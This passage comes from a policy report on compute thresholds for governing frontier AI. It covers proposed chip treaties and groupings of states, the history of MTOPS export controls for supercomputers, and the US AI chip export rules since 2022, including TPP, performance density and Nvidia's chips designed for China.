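| 16-bit | 30% | 6.7 years |

The first row applies to chips newer than the H100, some of which can work with 4-bit numbers. The treaty rates a chip by its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. A cluster of newer chips with the same rating as 16 H100s can therefore perform twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. The treaty counts each 4-bit operation as a full operation, so the cluster reaches the threshold sooner. However, 4-bit operations are less precise, so the resulting model may be worse.

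A delay of one to seven years is useful if the methods for training AI stay the same. If they improve threefold each year, the rate that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites, the chip threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same protection. By the third year, inspectors would have to look for single chips. This is why the draft restricts AI research as well as hardware.

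Combining clusters is another way to cheat. Ten clusters of 16 chips could in principle do in 73 days what one of them does in two years, if training across separate sites lost no efficiency. The draft prohibits linking small clusters in this way, but inspectors could enforce this only if they found the clusters.

### Groups of states built on chips

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement uses access to chips to decide which states belong, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty connects access to nuclear technology with inspections. An international agency would certify countries that regulated their frontier developers properly, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start with a unique identifier for every advanced chip and a registry of who holds it, then add records of each transfer and random audits, and later add security features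 to the chips themselves.

The states that control the supply chain would have to start such an agreement, but any state could join by meeting the standard. Belfield expected international governance to focus on five to ten companies, since few others could afford a frontier training run. This expectation depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. Belfield concedes that the case for the agreement would be much weaker otherwise.

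The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a US–Chinese agreement called Plan A, under which the two countries delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the two governments would count chips:

1. They take joint control of new supply by ordering chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, with auditors from both countries checking.
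2. They find existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide, and trace the rest through sales records.
3. They move almost all the chips to secure data centres that both sides can inspect.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Astral Codex Ten compares regulating AI chips to regulating controlled medicines. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and submit to inspection, and a buyer would need permission to resell a chip. Ordinary phones and laptops would be exempt, because training one frontier model on them would take 5–10% of those in the world today.

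The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, that many H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. The hidden chips would not all have the same owner, but a country that had a tenth of the world's chips and hid 1.5% of them would have 30,000, which could complete the run in about 14 weeks.

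The project estimates that a hidden programme would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage over the monitored ones. If so, imperfect counting limits how long the agreement can safely last but does not make it pointless. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly the hidden programme could improve its methods, which nobody outside it would know.

According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Plan A starts with two states and would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. It would not keep the number of developers small. The project predicts that in 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. The plan limits how capable their models can be and deliberately lets many companies reach that limit.

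Pax Silica is an existing group of states organised around the supply chain. Governments signed its declaration on 11 December 2025 at a summit that the US State Department convened in Washington. The Elcano Royal Institute lists nine members: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD have guest status.

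Pax Silica has no numerical threshold for membership. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes memory, and Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and some of the machinery. Australia has minerals, and the Emirates can supply money from their sovereign wealth funds. India hoped to join but was not in the group when it formed. The institute attributes this to India's lack of frontier capability at any critical step. The criterion is loose enough that Washington could justify including almost any country it wanted.

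Pax Silica would be a poor pacing group as it stands. It excludes China, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Taiwan, which fabricates most AI chips, is only a guest. The declaration is non-binding and is meant to secure supply and keep the United States and its partners ahead. But it suggests that governments can agree fairly easily on who matters in chip production. Taiwan's awkward diplomatic status need not prevent a stricter agreement. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and propose a similar arrangement for chips.

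### Makers, owners and developers

All of these proposals would have chip makers and chip owners help control what AI developers do. Only a few companies fill more than one of these roles. Google designs chips, owns more of them than anyone else and develops frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models mainly on chips that belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud companies.

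The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Company | Owned | Used for its frontier AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | probably a little under half of what it owns |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | perhaps half of what it owns |
| OpenAI | few; it mostly rents | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | few; it mostly rents | 1 million or more |
| xAI | most of what it uses | 600,000 to 700,000 |

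An agreement covering every company that owned at least two million H100-equivalents would include Google and Meta, and perhaps Microsoft and Amazon, but it would miss OpenAI and Anthropic. Lowering the threshold would not help, because more cloud companies would qualify before OpenAI did. Use is a better measure than ownership, because a threshold of 500,000 H100-equivalents used for frontier AI would cover all five companies in the table.

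Use is also harder to determine. Epoch AI calls its figures tentative. For OpenAI, it took the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity that the company disclosed for its data centres and converted that into chips by assuming a particular mix of Nvidia models. The figures for Google and Meta are rougher, because both companies use the same kinds of chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and Google also rents many out. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and counting that compute as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%.

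Rental contracts can also change the figures quickly. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. An ownership threshold would still count those chips as xAI's. A threshold based on use would count them as Anthropic's, and xAI could drop below 500,000 until it had built more. An agreement would have to specify how often to count each company's chips.

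The five companies together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, scientific models and other uses. Controlling every large stock of chips would therefore burden many companies that are not involved in frontier AI. A cap on chip production also might not slow the leaders at present, since OpenAI and Anthropic could outbid these other users for existing chips.

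Leading developers may come to hold most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In Epoch's illustration, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than chip production allowed, so a cap on production would limit them directly. A production threshold might therefore become more useful for pacing AI development as the frontier became more concentrated.

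Rapid growth in the stock of chips is a problem for any threshold set at a fixed number. One million H100-equivalents was about 5% of the total sold by the end of 2025. If that total keeps tripling each year, one million will be about 1.7% of it by the end of 2026 and 0.6% by the end of 2027. Many companies could then cross the threshold without getting any closer to the frontier.

Cloud companies could connect chips to the developers who use them. They already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long so that they can bill them, and Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as feasible now. Ansari describes one proposal in which a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and warn when the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. According to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), verifiers can also check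 how a company divides its compute between training and inference, or will be able to in the near future.

An agreement could then require reports from a few chip owners and use them to decide which developers to cover. However, developers that own their chips would have to report on themselves, and those that rent chips could spread their work among several providers, which would then need to share their records.

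### What could weaken a chip threshold

A chip threshold is most useful while advanced chips come from a few cooperative places. China is the most likely exception. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that campaigns for tighter chip controls, estimates that Huawei can make 200,000 AI chips a year, compared with an estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for one Nvidia model alone. Even if each Huawei chip matched an H100, 200,000 would be only about 1.5% of the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents that the world added in 2025. But the capacity figure appears to date from 2025, and Chinese output has very likely grown since. The Elcano Royal Institute expects China to lead in key parts of the chip industry within a few years.

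Chips made in Chinese factories could still be counted, because China also has only a few advanced chip makers, and both Plan A and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would put inspectors in them. But Chinese production would make China's consent more important. If the United States and its allies make nearly all advanced chips, they can refuse to supply a country that stays outside an agreement. Once China can make enough for itself and for export, that threat is much weaker, and a count that leaves out Chinese factories is badly incomplete.

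A way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories could have a larger effect, because inspectors could no longer rely on knowing where all the chips come from. Barnett (2026) considers this possibility in *The Closing Window* but regards it as speculative and unlikely soon, since new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature. Governments have more immediate control over the spread of existing methods, and Barnett recommends allowing chip-making equipment only into countries that are likely to accept future inspections.

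*The Closing Window*, which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats chips already sold as a bigger difficulty than new production. New chips come from a few known factories, while chips already sold could be anywhere, and smuggled ones may have left no sales records. A government that expects a ban might secretly stockpile chips before it takes effect. Even an honest government might refuse to let a rival's inspectors into military data centres, in which case the rival could not be sure that the chip count was complete.

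The Center for AI Safety cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. That is more than the 100,000 hidden chips in the earlier example, although the smuggled chips presumably went to many buyers rather than one data centre.

Scher and colleagues argue against ignoring the old chips and waiting for new ones to outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If the world's stock kept tripling every year, everything sold by the end of 2025 would be only about a ninth of the total two years later. But a hundred thousand hidden chips can do the same training run whether they are 1% or 0.1% of the world's stock. Their argument is convincing for a treaty that tries to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. It matters less for a pacing agreement, where the concern is whether a hidden developer can keep up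 with a frontier that uses more chips each year.

Governments have some ways to find the old chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers physical inspections and on-chip devices that report a chip's location. Inspections could begin immediately but require access to the sites, while the devices would mostly help with future chips. Ansari cites estimates that the more ambitious on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so they might not be in general use until the early 2030s, when chip production may be less concentrated.

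Barnett suggests that, until such controls exist, governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent from cloud companies. This would keep the chips in a few large data centres, where they are easier to track. It would also mean that more developers rent their chips, so ownership would be an even worse guide to who is developing AI, and governments would rely more on cloud companies to identify who was using the chips.

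## What happened to the computer-speed thresholds on export control lists?

The United States and its allies set thresholds for computer speed decades before anyone proposed a compute threshold for AI. In the 1990s an American company needed a licence to sell a computer above a certain speed to a buyer in Russia or China. The US government raised the main threshold for those two countries five times between 1996 and 2002, from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and stopped using the unit in 2006.

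### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep Western technology from strengthening the Soviet bloc's armed forces. Its members met regularly in Paris, maintained a common list of goods and could block one another's exports. CoCom dissolved in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict.

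Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and is much looser. Members still keep a common list, but each decides for itself what to license. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) points out that one member can sell what another has just refused to sell.

The lists describe goods by their technical characteristics. The entry for computers sets a speed threshold, and a company that wants to export a faster machine must apply to its government for a licence. The government considers the destination, the buyer and the likely use. Slower machines usually don't need a licence. Each government writes the list into its own law, and the United States has often added other thresholds.

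For most of the Cold War a speed threshold was hardly necessary, because the United States controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries. Personal computers made that impractical because factories around the world were producing millions of them, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on models such as IBM's PC-XT. The fastest machines were easier to control because they came almost entirely from the United States and Japan. The two governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales, and for seven years they used a list that named the ten or so fastest models. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports that manufacturers found the unpublished rules arbitrary. Congress then required a published definition of a supercomputer. Commerce's first proposal, in 1988, set the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations per second,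 the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s machine.

### What MTOPS measured

In June 1990 CoCom adopted a single score for all computers, called composite theoretical performance and measured in MTOPS. The score combines the number of operations each part of the machine could perform per second, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handles. An exporter can calculate it from the hardware specifications without running a program.

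The score is a poor guide to how quickly a computer finishes a real task, which also depends on how fast data move between memory and processors. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that experts had compared the scores with the performance of delivered machines in 1997. The scores differed from actual performance by up to a factor of two, and the experts thought the gap might grow.

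MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) is a rate, so it can be compared with a chip's peak speed but not with training compute, which is a total number of operations. The 1991 threshold for a supercomputer was 195 MTOPS, or about 2 × 10⁸ operations per second. One H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, about five million times that threshold, although its operations use lower-precision numbers.

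### The increases

The 195 MTOPS threshold came from a new agreement between the United States and Japan. It determined which machines needed special safeguards at the buyer's site, such as 24-hour surveillance or software that audited their use. In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise it to 2,000, but Japan would accept only 1,500.

In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, with a threshold of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including Russia, China, India and Israel, and its threshold was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

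| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Sales to civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Sales to civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Sales to civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Sales to any buyer in Tier 3 |
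| January 2001 | 85,000 | Sales to any buyer in Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Sales to any buyer in Tier 3 |

From 1999 the dates are those of the announcements, and some changes took effect weeks or months later. Several other thresholds were in force at the same time:

| Rule | Thresholds (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Military buyers in Tier 3 | 2,000 in 1996; 6,500 in January 2000; merged with the civilian threshold later that year |
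| Tier 2 | 10,000 in 1996; 20,000 in 1999; 33,000 and then 45,000 in 2000; abolished in 2001 |
| Advance notice of sales to Tier 3 | 2,000 under a law of 1997; 6,500 and then 12,500 in 2000; 28,000 in 2001 |
| General control list, which follows Wassenaar's | 260 until 1998, then 2,000; later 28,000; 190,000 in December 2003 |

The number 190,000 appears in both tables. In 2002 it became the maximum speed of computer that a Tier 3 buyer could get under an exception to the licensing rules. Almost two years later, the United States raised the threshold on its general list to the same figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2003), the Commerce Department's export control office, said this change carried out a Wassenaar decision of December 2002.

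From 1996 to 2002 the civilian threshold for Tier 3, which later covered all buyers there, rose 27-fold:

**Annual growth = (190,000 ÷ 7,000)^(1/6) ≈ 1.73**

The threshold rose by an average of 73% a year, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months. By the usual rule of thumb, chip performance doubled every 18 months. The threshold rose by about 17% a year until mid-1999 and then roughly tripled each year until January 2002.

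Ordinary Pentium III processors, used in many personal computers in 2001, scored between about 930 and 2,630 MTOPS, according to Intel figures that Wagner cites in *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. Even the slowest scored nearly five times the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer, and the fastest also exceeded the 1994 threshold. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, selling many of them to a civilian in Beijing would have required a licence.

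### Why the thresholds rose

The official reason for most of the threshold increases was mass-market processors. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) described machines of up to 6,500 MTOPS as uncontrollable because they were widely available. Fourteen months later, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) considered machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS widely available.

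The government based the 28,000 MTOPS threshold on a sales forecast. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers expected to sell one that scored 6,100 by the autumn. They also expected eight-processor computers scoring 26,000 to be common by early 2001, so the government set the threshold slightly above that.

Faster chips explain the later increases much less well. The threshold had risen almost sevenfold by 2002, mainly because ordinary businesses were buying computers with more processors. The chip behind the 2002 threshold, Intel's Itanium, scored 6,500 MTOPS, barely more than the chip manufacturers had expected in 2000, but a popular server contained 32 Itaniums and scored 190,000.

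Anyone could also link cheap computers into a cluster. GAO found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the threshold of 28,000 then in force for Tier 3 countries. India, a Tier 3 country, had at least one similar cluster at a scientific research centre. The rules applied to individual machines, so a buyer could import many small computers without a licence and connect them afterwards. A buyer could also import a machine with four processor slots and only one processor, then fill the other three.

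Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because the owner had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. In the mid-1990s, some programs could not run on clusters at all, especially those in which every part of the calculation constantly depended on results from the others.

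Foreign supply was a weaker reason, at least at first. GAO's earlier *Export Controls* (1998) found that subsidiaries of US companies, which had to follow US rules, dominated the market abroad. Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls, and the machines that Russia, China and India built were believed to be limited. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. By 2006 Chinese clusters ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, which made the argument from foreign supply much stronger.

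Lobbying also influenced the thresholds. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) describes a contest between people who wanted to promote trade and people who feared the spread of weapons. Computer companies had pressed for looser rules during the 1992 election campaign, and makers of office workstations were annoyed that their products now counted as supercomputers. The trade side won almost every dispute in the first years of the Clinton administration.

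### The controllability test

The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned *Building on the Basics* to help them choose the 1996 thresholds. Goodman and colleagues begin with three premises, all of which must be true for a threshold to make sense:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need very fast computers.
2. Countries of concern have the scientific and military skill to work on those problems.
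3. Fast computers have features that allow governments to control their spread.

If either of the first two is false, there is no reason to have a threshold, and if the third is false, there is no way to enforce one. Goodman and colleagues turn the premises into a range:

**fastest uncontrollable computer < threshold < least that an important use needs**

The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern could get anyway, by making it, buying it elsewhere or smuggling it. Goodman and colleagues estimated that speed from a machine's size, the number sold, the number of companies and resellers offering it, and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. They assumed a model could no longer be controlled two years after its launch. Their estimate for mid-1995 was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected the bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before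 the end of the decade.

To find the upper bound, they asked people who designed weapons or ran military systems for the least powerful computer that would do the job usefully. The answer often depended on how quickly the results were needed. A program that detects an incoming missile has to finish in seconds, while an aircraft designer can wait overnight. One group of uses, including the development of acoustic sensors, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000.

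A sensible threshold in 1995 therefore lay between roughly 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. A government would choose the bottom of the range to control everything it could, or the top if it cared more about trade. Goodman and colleagues saw little reason to go above 7,000, since that would give up control over the first group of uses for little commercial gain.

The market pushes the lower bound up, and the upper bound tends to fall as better algorithms reduce the computing that a particular use needs. Goodman and colleagues forecast that the lower bound would pass the starting points of both groups of uses by 2000. After that, a threshold could be useful only for the more demanding uses in those groups or for new ones. They expected some new uses to appear, particularly in military operations, but the computing needed for many existing uses could already no longer be controlled. A large number of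 research and testing programs needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, as did the design of the F-22 fighter. The computing needed to design a nuclear weapon that would explode was also no longer controllable.

Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year. The test can help to choose a number, and it can also show that no number would work. Its weak point is deciding when a computer's export can no longer be controlled.

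### Auditors and Congress

In 1998 GAO criticised this part of the study. GAO found no empirical evidence that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and the study's criteria were vague. For instance, the number of units at which a model of computer became hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. The study also assumed that stopping the leaks would be too expensive, without estimating the cost.

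GAO was equally critical of how the administration used the study. Officials could not explain why they had set the threshold for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to the study, exports of computers below 4,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. Nobody had assessed what countries of concern would do with faster computers, and the Defense Department said it had not been asked to. The Energy Department finished a study of the nuclear risks in June 1998, two and a half years after the decision, and concluded that fast computers would help China's weapons programme most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests.

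The 1996 rules cut the number of computer export licences from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a customer in Russia or China was civilian or military, and they sometimes got it wrong or ignored the rules. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law. A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute and had to be returned. Military buyers still needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, so the higher threshold was not the only problem in these cases. The exporters had also failed to apply the licence requirement to the right buyers.

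Congress reacted in November 1997 by tightening the rules for Tier 3. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Officials also had to check each machine after delivery. The president could raise the notification threshold only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days, a period Congress later shortened to 60.

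This created a lot of work on computers that hardly mattered. In January 2002, the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers no longer fast enough to need controls. But the law's supporters had a reasonable complaint. In 1999, a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that Chinese buyers were linking slower computers together, and that it was often impossible to tell private Chinese companies from state ones. The committee wanted intelligence agencies to assess the threat every year.

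In its second report, in December 2000, GAO called the whole system ineffective. The law required the president to address every militarily significant use of computers up to the new threshold. The Pentagon already had a list of 172 such uses from a 1998 follow-up to the Stanford study, but the president's report on the increase to 28,000 MTOPS mentioned only 22. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the increase had just released. GAO also objected that the president's report did not describe what harm Russia or China could do with any of these uses.

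The next month, the outgoing Clinton administration tripled the threshold to 85,000 MTOPS. It said it would have preferred to drop most controls on computer hardware, but the 1997 law prevented this. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant part of that law.

### The change of measure in 2006

By the early 2000s almost nobody defended MTOPS on technical grounds. Cheap processors had gained circuits for video and sound that perform many operations on short numbers. MTOPS counted these operations, which overstated the processors' power for scientific computing by up to a factor of two. MTOPS also gave a collection of ordinary processors the same score as a purpose-built supercomputer that was much better at some military work.

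In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed on a replacement called Adjusted Peak Performance, and the United States adopted it in April 2006. It counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives different weights to two kinds of processor. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole series of numbers, mostly went into expensive supercomputers. In simplified form:

**Adjusted Peak Performance = 0.9 × vector speed + 0.3 × other speed**

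Both speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and the result is in "weighted teraflops". The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a supercomputer made of vector processors would reach at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and one made of ordinary processors would reach at 2.5 trillion.

The weights were a rough estimate of how the two kinds of machine performed on a range of real programs. They also let the government concentrate on special-order machines that few companies could make. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) said that the threshold took account of the clusters China had already built from ordinary parts. The United States thus largely stopped trying to control computing power that people could assemble themselves.

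The new threshold was not very far ahead of the market. The bureau expected a single chip with a score of 0.0384 to be in production by the end of 2007, and twenty of those chips together would exceed the threshold.

### Did the thresholds fail?

This history can be read as a failure. The civilian threshold of 7,000 MTOPS lasted three and a half years, and each of the next three lasted about half a year. By 2000 the government was setting thresholds slightly above the speed of the computers companies would soon be selling, so the thresholds controlled only computers that had not yet become popular. As early as 1991, the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* included a passage that called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them to advances in computing.

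The opposite reading is that the thresholds were supposed to rise. Nobody needed to keep a 1991 supercomputer from China forever, and a government that tried would eventually have had to require export licenses for home computers. The difference that mattered was between the best machines and the ones anyone could buy. In June 1995, at least 250 installations worldwide were above the lower bound that Goodman and colleagues had calculated. Even a control that a determined country could evade might force it to spend more money and time.

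There is quite good evidence that controls bought time during the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues knew of few cases in which a country of concern had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. Johnston attributes this to the machines being large, rare and dependent on the manufacturer for support. In 1991 Russian factories still could not make the equivalent of Intel's 386 processor, which was in most American desktop computers, although Soviet industry had many problems besides export controls.

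It is much harder to show that the thresholds bought any worthwhile time after 1996, because useful computers were no longer large or rare and the government did not find out what its thresholds were delaying. The government was probably right to raise them, since keeping them low would have burdened exporters without stopping buyers from building clusters. But the increases mostly reflected what buyers could already do.

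### What carries over to AI developers

The controllability test applies to AI with small changes. The lower bound becomes the most compute an actor can use unnoticed, and the upper bound becomes the least compute that produces a dangerous capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow sixteen unmonitored H100s, which could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. Dangerous capabilities might begin at 10²⁴ FLOP with today's methods, though that figure is only a guess. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, this hundredfold gap will close in a little over four years, even if the limit on unmonitored clusters never rises.

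Export rules counted computers individually, so linking smaller machines into a cluster was an obvious way around them. The treaty draft's ban on linking small clusters is meant to prevent the same workaround. A law that counts only the compute used to train a single model is more vulnerable to this kind of evasion, because a developer can get useful results by combining several models that each fall below the threshold.

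Measures of computing performance become outdated as hardware changes. MTOPS overweighted operations on short numbers, which were of little use for nuclear simulations. AI developers now do much of their training with short numbers, so a measure that excludes them, as Adjusted Peak Performance does, would leave out much of that computation. The designers of AI thresholds should expect to change the formula as well as the number. The US has already changed both since 2022 in its rules on AI chips, the most direct descendants of the computer rules.

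The main difference is that the export lists governed goods. When the United States raised a threshold, some computers no longer needed a licence, but no country joined or left CoCom or Wassenaar as a result. Governments chose the members of those groups by alliance and negotiation. Officials also assigned countries to tiers using six criteria, such as their weapons programmes, export controls and relations with the United States, rather than computing power.

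Computer manufacturers mostly wanted the export control threshold raised for everyone. In a pacing agreement among AI developers, however, a higher threshold could release one company from its promises while its rivals remained bound. A company just above the threshold would therefore have a reason to lobby for an increase, and its rivals would have a reason to resist.

Each increase in the computer thresholds also removed controls on machines that were still useful for weapons work, since a computer that could help to design a nuclear weapon in 1996 could still do so in 2002. Raising an AI threshold would have the same drawback if the threshold were meant to prevent a fixed harm, but not if it were meant only to slow the leading developers.

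The 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan is the closest thing in this history to a small group of developers. It had two members because those two countries made almost all the world's supercomputers, and nobody needed a numerical threshold to identify them. By late 1990 several European companies seemed ready to enter the market without being bound by the agreement, which was one reason the two governments had to renegotiate it.

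## Have the AI chip thresholds set since 2022 lasted longer?

In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China any AI chip that scored 4,800 or more on a measure of processing speed and exchanged data quickly with other chips. A score of 4,800 still triggers the licence requirement in December 2026, so the threshold has lasted about as long as the final MTOPS threshold and longer than the earlier ones. But its practical effect has changed a lot, because Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the limits, two administrations rewrote the rules around the number, and smugglers took some restricted chips to China.

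### The 2022 limits and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it reached both of these limits:

- **Bandwidth:** the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting memory.
- **Processing:** the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, came to at least 4,800. A chip could reach this with 300 trillion operations at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

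The bandwidth limit made some sense, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, and officials would normally refuse a licence.

Both limits closely matched Nvidia's A100, then its standard chip for AI data centres, which had a bandwidth of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a processing score of 4,992. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. Nvidia could sell both without a licence because each reached only one of the two limits.

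### TPP and performance density

A year later the government closed this gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials had learned that some chips below the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. The new rule dropped bandwidth, as The National Law Review (2023) noted, and gave the processing score a clearer definition and a name, total processing performance (TPP):

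**TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length**

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. It is the basic step in running a neural network, and the industry counts it as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The A100 can perform 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Exporters must ignore the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

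Manufacturers' published speeds already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so TPP is the published speed times the bit length. The H200's speed in the table comes from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The A100 and H100 figures are Nvidia's, and the H20 figure is the one analysts commonly report.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Treatment of sales to China |
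|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | Restricted by the 2022 rule |
| H100 | 989.5 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | Restricted by the 2022 rule |
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | Below the 2023 limits; licence required from April 2025 by a letter to Nvidia |
| H200 | 989.5 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | Restricted by the 2023 rule; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The A800 and H800 had the same TPP as the A100 and H100, so the 2023 rule restricted them too.

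A limit on TPP alone would have left another gap, because buyers could get the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. The 2023 rule therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. A processor of 811 square millimetres, close to the largest that factories can print in one piece, has a density of 5.92 if its TPP is 4,800. A processor with a third of the area and a third of the TPP has the same density, so the rule restricts it too.

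For chips meant for data centres, the 2023 limits were as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice and a 25-day government review |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice and a 25-day government review |

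Chips for other uses, such as gaming, were exempt below a TPP of 4,800 and needed only advance notice above it. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, and Nvidia soon released a slower version for China. A high-end consumer product had exceeded the threshold within about a year, much as personal computers came to exceed the old definition of a supercomputer.

### The H20

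Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, fell below every limit in the table. Its TPP is 2,368, which is 1.3% under the 2,400 limit. It uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre processor with much of the computing power disabled, so its density is 2.9, a little under the 3.2 limit. A buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100.

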